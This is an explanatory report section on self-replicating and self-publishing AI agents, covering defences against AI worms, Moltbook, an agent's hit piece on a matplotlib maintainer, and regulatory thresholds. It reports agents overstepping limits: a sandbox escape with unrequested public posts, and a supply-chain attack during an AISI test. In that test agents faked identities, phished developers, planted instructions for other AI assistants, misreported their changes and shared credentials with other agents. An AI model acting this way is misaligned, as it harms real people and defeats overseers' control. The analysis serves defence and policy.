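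The response to the break-ins of July 2026 is less encouraging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These are ways of holding a known company to account after the event. A self-sustaining population of AI copies might have no such company behind it, and somebody would have to coordinate removing the copies from machines in many countries.

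Given the objections, a large population of AI copies renting servers from cloud companies looks unlikely to last. The objections are weaker for a worm that takes over machines without paying.

### What each defence removes

Defences can reduce the number of new copies, increase the share removed, or both.

| Defence | What it removes | Against copies on many privately owned devices |
|---|---|---|
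| Patching | Ways into new machines | Often fails, because many devices never receive updates |
| Dividing networks | Routes from one machine to others | Little help if devices are open to the internet |
| Revoking credentials | Access through stolen or borrowed accounts | Fails where a device needs no login |
| Cutting off rented machines | Running copies | Fails, because no provider controls the devices |
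| Removing hosted weights | A source of new copies | Fails if copies carry their own weights |
| Sharing incident reports | Delay before other defenders act | Helps only if somebody can act on the report |

Patching protects machines that the worm has not yet reached, but does nothing to copies already running. Even partial patching can greatly slow the worm's spread. If a worm picks its targets at random and owners close every route into half of the vulnerable machines, *b* falls by about half. In the four-day example, one copy would then become about 13 in 30 days instead of 181.

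Vetted defenders could also get a capable model before its open release, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters about a four-month head start, and the median respondent in both groups thought it would reduce the risk from worms that people make with AI's help. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and each survey round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

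Dividing a network limits the spread of a worm like Toronto's and could also cut its small agents off from the GPU servers that do their reasoning. Guan and colleagues say their worm has no single point of failure. That is true if it has taken over several GPU servers, but each server may support many agents on weaker machines, so cleaning the GPU servers first would disable far more copies than cleaning the same number of office computers.

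Revoking a credential stops a copy from using it, and the copy may fail if it depends on the associated account for money or storage. Software already running on a machine may keep running, so defenders also have to clean the machine. They have to find every stolen credential too. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on 19 July with keys that earlier agents had left in storage.

A provider can immediately stop a copy running on a rented machine by cutting off the machine, without the customer's help. This is the most direct defence in the table. It works best if providers tell one another which customers they have removed, because otherwise a person who has lent an agent one account can open another with a different provider.

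A public model library can also take down the weights that a worm downloads, but this stops new copies only if they depend on that library. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could carry its weights or download them again from a public source. Many other computers also hold copies of a popular open model, and removing it from the library would inconvenience its legitimate users.

Sharing incident reports can bring all the other defences into use sooner, though it removes nothing by itself. In July, Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI discovered the connection. If the two companies had compared records earlier, OpenAI might have checked its own systems before agents got into its research cluster. A useful report would describe what providers should look for without giving other attackers instructions.

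### Copies on household devices

Most of these defences depend on an organisation that controls many machines and has a reason to act. A worm on television boxes and smart ovens would run on devices owned by thousands of people, most of whom would not know it was there. Limits and refusals built into commercial AI services would not help either, because it would not use those services. This is why Zhou and Freeman say it would have "no centralized point to shut off".

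Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Ordinary malware has already proved hard to clear from such devices. In 2016 the Mirai malware infected large numbers of cameras and home routers. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a device that still had its factory password could be infected again within minutes. Removing malware without fixing the weakness that let it in raises *d* but leaves *b* unchanged.

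An AI worm would find these devices harder to live on than Mirai did. Anthropic's experiment needed 15 television boxes to run one model, and if the set-up has no spare boxes, losing any one of them stops the model. If each box has a 2% chance of being unplugged or losing its connection on a given day (again an invented figure), the chance that all 15 stay available is

0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

Such a group would therefore break about one day in four unless the worm could replace missing boxes. People switch off televisions for reasons unrelated to malware, so some of the removal would be accidental.

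Internet providers can warn customers whose devices are infected or block the devices' traffic, and manufacturers can send out fixes for devices they still support. Both would need time to agree on what to block or fix, and they would have some if a worm took days to double the number of devices it had infected. But blocking a whole household's connection also cuts off people's work and phone calls, and makers of very cheap devices may offer no updates.

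Clark suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet to act as a kind of white blood cell. There is a precedent from the 1970s, when a program called Reaper moved across the ARPANET deleting copies of Creeper, an early worm. Today, a defensive agent that entered people's devices without permission would break the law in many countries and could damage the devices it was meant to protect. Guan and colleagues propose a safer version, in which organisations adapt worms' methods to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. That avoids the problem of permission, but it would do little for a forgotten television box, whose owner is unlikely to run such a tool.

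## Publishing content online without human direction

An agent that cannot copy itself may still be able to publish online. A website can usually remove a post far more easily than anyone can clear a worm from thousands of television boxes, but people may run any code in the post before it is removed.

### What an agent needs in order to post

The agent needs a tool that can send requests to a website, an account or key that the website accepts, and a set-up in which nobody has to approve its messages. The tool is rarely an obstacle, since a browser that can open a page can usually submit a form too. Messages also go out without approval unless somebody adds an approval step.

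Setting up an AI agent that publishes online by itself used to take programming skill. United Nations University credits OpenClaw, a free program that spread in early 2026, with opening agents to "anyone who could type a WhatsApp message". An OpenClaw agent has a text file describing its personality. It can wake every few hours, look at a website, decide whether to post and go dormant again, without a person operating it.

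Getting an account can be harder. Before Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, it tried to pay for a phone number to register an email address. According to Anthropic, that failed, and the model had to find another way to get an address that PyPI would accept. An agent doesn't have to register an account if its owner gives it one that is already logged in.

### How much a person decided

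People say that an AI system "posted by itself" about events in which humans played very different parts.

| Kind of post | What a person decided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | That this post should go out | A shop owner tells an agent to publish a notice |
| Within a standing task | The general task, but not this post | An agent comments on a forum every few hours |
| Unintended | Something else, and the agent added the post | An agent told to escape a sandbox also publishes how it did so |
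| Under a false identity | Anything from the exact words to nothing at all | An agent invents an engineer to vouch for its code |

A false identity can occur with any of the other three, since a person can order a fake review or an agent can invent one. It is often unclear whether a post falls within a standing task or is unintended. For example, an owner who tells an agent to improve scientific software has not asked it to attack a volunteer who rejects its work, but may not have forbidden it either.

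Readers usually cannot tell these cases apart because the evidence is in the agent's instructions and logs, which are on the owner's computer or with the company that runs the model.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity, and screenshots of their posts spread around the world. The forum claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them. People could also post directly under an agent's name.

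Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post may do so at any time. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li counted agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 55,932 agents in the data, 9,838 (fewer than a fifth) had at least five posts. By this measure, 15.3% of those 9,838 were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

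The 15.3% is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes on an exact schedule and posts at random on a share *p* of those occasions. Its CoV is then

CoV = √(1 − *p*)

which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts on half the occasions has a CoV of about 0.71 and falls into the middle group, even if nobody prompts it. Random skipping would not usually push the figure above 1, so it does not explain the 54.8%. A long outage could, unless the analyst leaves it out. Ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give a CoV of about 1.5.

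Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li treats this as confirmation of the method. The result suggests that these agents had attentive owners, but an attentive owner may still let the agent choose what to post. Li compares the 87.7% with an overall figure of 36.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% given elsewhere in the paper.

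*Humans on Moltbook*, by Propensity Labs, used writing style instead of timing to estimate that people had written about two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. The method relied mainly on a language model's judgement, which is weak evidence for any single post. But Li also found that none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Both results suggest that people were most involved in the posts that attracted the most attention. The forum is therefore poor evidence of what agents would write without human direction, though it is good evidence that many agents can post on a schedule.

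### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Its maintainers require a human who understands the code to be involved in every proposed change. In February 2026 Shambaugh closed a proposal from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) reports that the agent was responding to a task labelled "good first issue", which projects often set aside for newcomers.

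The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

Shambaugh thought it likely that nobody had told the agent to write the post, while 404 Media referred to an "alleged AI agent". The operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of Shambaugh's fourth post about the case, describes an agent that ran on a schedule with minimal supervision and used models from several companies. The operator could not say when some lines, including "Don't stand down", had entered the agent's personality file. If this account is true, the post came from a standing task whose instructions had changed without the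 operator noticing. However, the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part.

Shambaugh points out that no central body can shut down such agents, because they run on personal computers and use a mixture of commercial and open models. A company can cut off an agent that uses its commercial model, but first it has to trace a blog post to one of its customers. That is harder when the agent divides its work among several companies' models.

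### What Claude Mythos Preview added

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of an earlier version of the model. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its escape on several hard-to-find but public websites. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* adds that, according to Anthropic, the model did not access its own weights.

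The system had been told to escape and send the message, so only the posts were unintended. Anthropic saw them as an attempt to show that it had succeeded. The posts could still have caused harm, because publishing a security flaw before it is fixed tells other people how to exploit it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes another case from the system card, in which an early version of the model put internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. An agent can do this without escaping if it has a tool that can publish.

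### The UK institute's test in July 2026

The most serious known case occurred between 25 and 28 July 2026, during the hacking test that led AISI to pause its riskiest work. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for hacking exercises, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

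| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models did so in none of their runs, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a true rate as high as about 7% could still produce no cases in 44 runs.

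In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent searched the public internet for words connected with the exercise and found a real but unrelated program on GitHub, a code-sharing site. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes the mistake to coincidental matches. The agent decided to attempt a supply-chain attack, in which it would get malicious code into the program and so attack through software that other people trusted.

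The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and proposed a change that looked like an ordinary bug fix. It emailed the project's maintainers under false names to press for approval. It also hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed the malware and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent denied the accusation, then supported its denial from a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, a German engineer. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, it planned to wait a few minutes so that the second comment would look independent. The agent then used the first account to publicly thank the second for verifying the code.

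Demir began to doubt himself, but he stood by the warning after Anthropic's Claude chatbot confirmed his suspicion about the code. The agent rewrote the record of its changes and described the malicious part as an accident. Nobody had to approve what the agent sent, so the project's own review was the only approval step. The maintainer refused the proposal for security reasons.

A GitHub user outside AISI who was suspicious of some of the agent's code ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment but, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, took nothing. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

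### Notes for other agents

AISI ran its agents separately, but some found one another through GitHub. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own account's login details so that other agents on the same test could use them, and left instructions for working together. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes a shared folder with rules for how agents could avoid using up a common limit on requests, and an appeal to share any solutions.

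Later agents found and reused these accounts and materials. They communicated through a public website, much as OpenAI's agents had passed commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Separating the sandboxes from each other therefore could not have prevented the contact.

In its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol made attack tools reachable from the public internet. To do this, it registered accounts with six internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. Mythos 5 also exposed attack tools to the internet in four of its runs.

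### What AISI had allowed

AISI gave these agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. None of the agents escaped from a sandbox or tried to.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It says it had not been clear that models trained to behave as intended would need such instructions.

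In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. This may also have pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

The alert came on 28 July from general network monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

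Experts disagree about what to blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the lack of monitoring.

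Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the deception, because AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network but had not asked for an invented engineer to discredit a student. Martin's explanation is compatible with the other two, since a monitor is useful whatever the reason for the behaviour.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

The Mythos 5 agent called its targets "personas" and often stated that they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The AISI researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in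 a simulation with no internet access.

With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial. When asked directly in the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Evidence about harm had little effect on what the model did, so a mistaken belief is a poor explanation for the attack. An explicit ban cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, which is still far too high for an agent with an open internet connection. The drop suggests that the missing instruction in July mattered.

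The model's reasons were often bad. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven, but it also showed more signs of suspecting a test, so its restraint might not carry over to real work.

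### Controls on posting

The most direct control is to make a person approve each message before it is sent. This works for a shop with one agent, but takes too long with many. Moltbook had about 88 agents for every human account behind them. An agent that wakes every four hours could post six times a day, so one owner might have to check 528 posts a day, which would take 4.4 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewers also miss things they do not understand, such as malware inside a plausible bug fix. And approving an agent's emails does not stop it from posting through a web browser that it can use freely.

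A key with narrow permissions limits what the agent can do on a website, for example by letting it save drafts but not publish them, or post on only one page. The website enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model ignores its instructions. The agent can get around the limit if it can open another account or finds a more powerful key. On Moltbook, by contrast, anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent, and nothing limited how often.

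Platforms can set rules for automated accounts and remove those that break them. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of all comments before the forum intervened and 0.5% afterward. But a platform's rules apply only on that platform. Matplotlib's rule let Shambaugh reject the agent's code, but it could not stop the agent from writing about him on a blog. Enforcement also tends to come late. In the AISI case, GitHub suspended the false identities only after the agent had used them.

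Sign-up checks add time or expense to opening each new account. They made it hard for Bottleneck Labs' agent to advertise an app, but did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from opening accounts with six services. Websites could demand proof of identity, as banks do, but this would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A verified name would also show only who is responsible for an account, not whether that person or an agent wrote a particular post.

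Labels that mark a post or account as automated help readers when the operator is honest, but an agent posing as a German engineer will not use one. Moltbook had the reverse problem, because the forum presented its posts as written by AI when people were writing some of them.

Logs can show who or what decided to publish a post, although they cannot retract it. AISI used logs to review all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, and then scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. Shambaugh had no such logs and could not tell whose computer the agent was running on. AISI's logs would have been more useful if a monitor had been reading them during the test. The monitor could have raised an alarm when the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning refused to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering.

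The kind of live monitoring AISI has since introduced can also block actions outside a test's scope. But a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can fail, as Anthropic found in the PyPI case. Checking a message's destination avoids that weakness, but it doesn't stop harmful posts to approved websites.

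## Company thresholds and legal rules

Monitoring agents, closing off sandboxes and guarding weights cost money and slow work down, so a company has reasons to put them off. Some developers have therefore committed in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold a model back.

Suppose a company promises not to release any model that copies itself in at least half of its test runs until the company has better security. If a new model succeeds in 60% of runs, the company must improve its security or delay the release, even if a competitor is about to release something similar. The promise is most useful if the company makes it before it has a finished product waiting.

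### Anthropic's trigger of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, named misuse and "autonomy and replication" as two general sources of catastrophic risk. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. A model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse much more likely, or if it succeeded at half of a set of replication tasks in the laboratory with nobody trying to stop it. A model also reached ASL-3 if extra training costing less than 1% of the original training could bring it to that point.

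Anthropic promised to protect such a model with security that criminals would probably fail to break, and to pause training if that security was not ready. If a model was already well past the threshold, executives would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

The tests were meant to give an early warning. Anthropic tested its models each time their effective computing (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the trigger at a sixth of the effective computing at which the danger would begin. A model that only just missed the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be at

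4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67%

of the dangerous level.

Anthropic did not expect an ASL-3 model to escape and survive. The ASL-3 safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model, because thieves might misuse or improve it. For ASL-4, Anthropic tentatively described a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

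### How replication left the thresholds

In October 2024, version 2 of Anthropic's policy replaced the replication trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint did not automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready, publish an update and start fuller tests, mainly of whether the model could automate AI research. It said it had first chosen replication to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

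Version 3, from February 2026, has four thresholds, none of which concerns replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It does promise to delay a highly capable model if the model's safety case is too weak and Anthropic has a clear lead, or if the safeguards fall short when all of Anthropic's main competitors have strong ones.

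OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included the ability to survive and replicate. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For the research categories, it promises to develop threat models and better tests.

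Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped that level and added deceptive alignment as a risk. A September 2025 revision addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

| Developer | Earlier treatment of replication | Later treatment |
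|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trigger for stronger safeguards (2023) | Checkpoint (2024), then no threshold (2026) |
| OpenAI | Part of a tracked category (2023) | Research category (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | A level of its own (2024) | No level of its own (2025) |
| Meta | Not covered in its February 2025 framework, which dealt with cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A separate risk with its own tests (2025) | Still tested separately (February 2026) |

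The Shanghai laboratory's framework has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. In the laboratory's first results, most models were below the yellow line for self-replication, some reasoning models were above it, and none had crossed the red line. But the framework does not bind Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests.

### The dispute over the dropped thresholds

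Critics objected soon after each change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a response to version 2, points out that the policy mentioned replication only in a parenthesis and did not cover models stealing their own weights. The first version referred to "containment", which included escape, whereas the second referred only to security. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the idea that replication matters only if somebody can describe the specific harm it would cause. Mowshowitz calls it "doomed" to defend only against attacks one can lay out in detail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises other parts of the document but considers the research categories a good addition.

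The more serious accusation is that companies remove thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic's research thresholds give this some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 had no threshold at that level.

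The case is weaker for replication. Anthropic dropped replication as a trigger in October 2024, six months before AISI found that the best models could not pass a simple identity check. Anthropic also put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 because of the risk from weapons, so its most capable models still had them. However, Anthropic's explanation supports raising the threshold better than it supports removing it. In 2023 the company had already sketched a higher threshold, replication in the real world, but it did not adopt it.

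It was also unclear which test counted. A comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* examines an early-warning test of five tasks that Anthropic had used under the first policy. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The commenter concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy but may have chosen a poor test. Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks, and that one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment first.

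Anthropic's general defence of version 3 is that fixed thresholds had worked less well than it hoped. It found that models could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to tell from tests whether they had crossed it, which made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, adds that the company had always been free to revise the policy. He is right, but outsiders get little assurance from a commitment that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

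*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. It describes the new requirement to publish regular risk reports as valuable, but notes that these still rely largely on the company's own account. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

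### Whether broader thresholds cover replication

Companies can argue that they still cover replication under broader headings. In version 2, Anthropic treated long software tasks as a step towards both automated research and replication, so the same tests could give warning of both. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses the security of model weights and sandboxes as part of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

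This works only if a model reaches the broader threshold before it can replicate. Under Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, one way to reach the research threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress. If a normal year multiplies effective computing by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by

9² = 81

Qwen3.6-27B is nowhere near able to do that, yet it copied itself through three successive machines in Palisade's experiment. Those machines had no defences, and a system would need much more ability to survive against determined opponents. But a research threshold set at this level cannot serve as a warning of the simpler replication that researchers have already demonstrated.

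The sabotage threshold applies to AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, such as those working inside a major AI company. It doesn't cover an agent on a stolen server or a group of television boxes, because that agent has no such access.

Anthropic reached its research threshold in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based this finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The planned response includes work on much stronger security, central records of all critical AI development, and outside review of risk reports. These measures would make it harder for Claude to take its own weights, but they would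 not affect models that anyone can download.

Anthropic did not restore replication to its thresholds after the spreading experiments or the break-ins of 2026. The company revised its policy in late May and again on 8 July, after the Palisade and Toronto results, but changed other thresholds. It still listed the July version as current on 2 December. The changes OpenAI announced in August were to sandboxes, credentials and monitoring.

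Anthropic has changed its practice more than its thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

### The Beijing red line

The red line that Pan and colleagues invoked is stricter than any of these thresholds. Scientists drew it up in March 2024 at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* holds that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the signatories. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation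 on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, and the officials responded enthusiastically.

The words "be able to" make the rule stricter than a ban on unapproved copying. Such a ban would apply only when a system copied itself without approval, and the researchers in every published spreading experiment had approved the copying. The stricter rule would already apply to a model that could copy itself without approval. Qwen3.6-27B probably breaks it, at least on poorly defended machines, because its weights contain no check for human approval.

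The statement also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. It therefore seems not to cover a Claude model installing a much weaker Qwen model, even though the Qwen model might then copy itself.

Later proposals have repeated the idea, but none is binding. The World Economic Forum (2025) listed unauthorised self-replication among its examples of red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter, urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. It suggested a ban on autonomous replication as one possibility but did not call for any particular limit, according to an encyclopedia article, *Global call for AI red lines*. Governments had not agreed on limits by early December. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 by a national standards committee, also names self-replication as a risk, but it is guidance, not law.

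### The European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer than most laws to addressing replication directly. Its preamble mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves", and its binding articles require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

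The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. When developers look for risks, they must consider a list of capabilities that includes self-replication. They must also define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and hold back or withdraw a model whose risk exceeds those levels. The Code therefore requires something like a threshold but lets each developer decide where to set it.

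Signatories must also protect against models that try to take their own weights. If a model succeeds, the developer has to send the Commission's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of it.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

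Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the first test of these powers concerns that summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and asked the companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was assessing their replies by 6 December. Faisal writes that formal cases could open in December, though the decision may slip into January.

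Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. The exemption is a reasonable defence for OpenAI's unreleased research model, which ran most of the agents involved, but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act would be weakest while a developer tests a new model's most dangerous abilities.

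### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These risks include a model evading its developer's or user's control in a way that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't mention replication. Developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight.

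Developers must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that copied itself to an outside server and harmed nobody would not count, though the developer might still have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU could demand from a large company.

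New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither state law prohibits building a model that can replicate.

### A copy with no operator

Suppose an open-weight model is copying itself between stolen machines, and the person who started it has lost interest or cannot be found. All of these rules apply to people and companies, so each depends on finding a person or company that can still intervene.

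| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect on copies already running |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | The developer, if it has adopted one | None, because the developer has already released the weights |
| EU AI Act | The company that put the model on the EU market | The Commission could order a withdrawal, which would not stop running copies |
| SB 53 | Developers of very large models | None, beyond a possible duty to report |
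| Beijing statement | Nobody | None |
| Laws against hacking | Whoever released the copies | Police could arrest that person, but the copies might keep running |

For an open model, such as one of Alibaba's, a replication threshold is useful only before the company publishes the weights. Anthropic recognised this in 2023, when it warned that a model with published weights might never pass its ASL-3 safety tests, because people could retrain it to remove the safeguards.

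The model may also be too small for the strictest rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for a model with 27 billion parameters, training would have taken

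6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

operations, which is 58% of the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but somebody first has to recognise the danger. Retraining a model to remove its refusals would not usually make the person responsible for it under the EU's rules either. The Commission's guidelines generally set that bar at a third of the original training effort, and removing refusals takes far less.

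Other laws could still apply to the machines that run a self-copying AI. A court can order a cloud provider to disconnect a server, and customer-identification rules might help investigators find out who rented it. For household devices, the most useful law may be the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, although it does not deal specifically with AI models. From December 2027, it will require makers of connected products sold in the EU to fix security flaws throughout a stated support period, but this will not help with the television boxes people already own.
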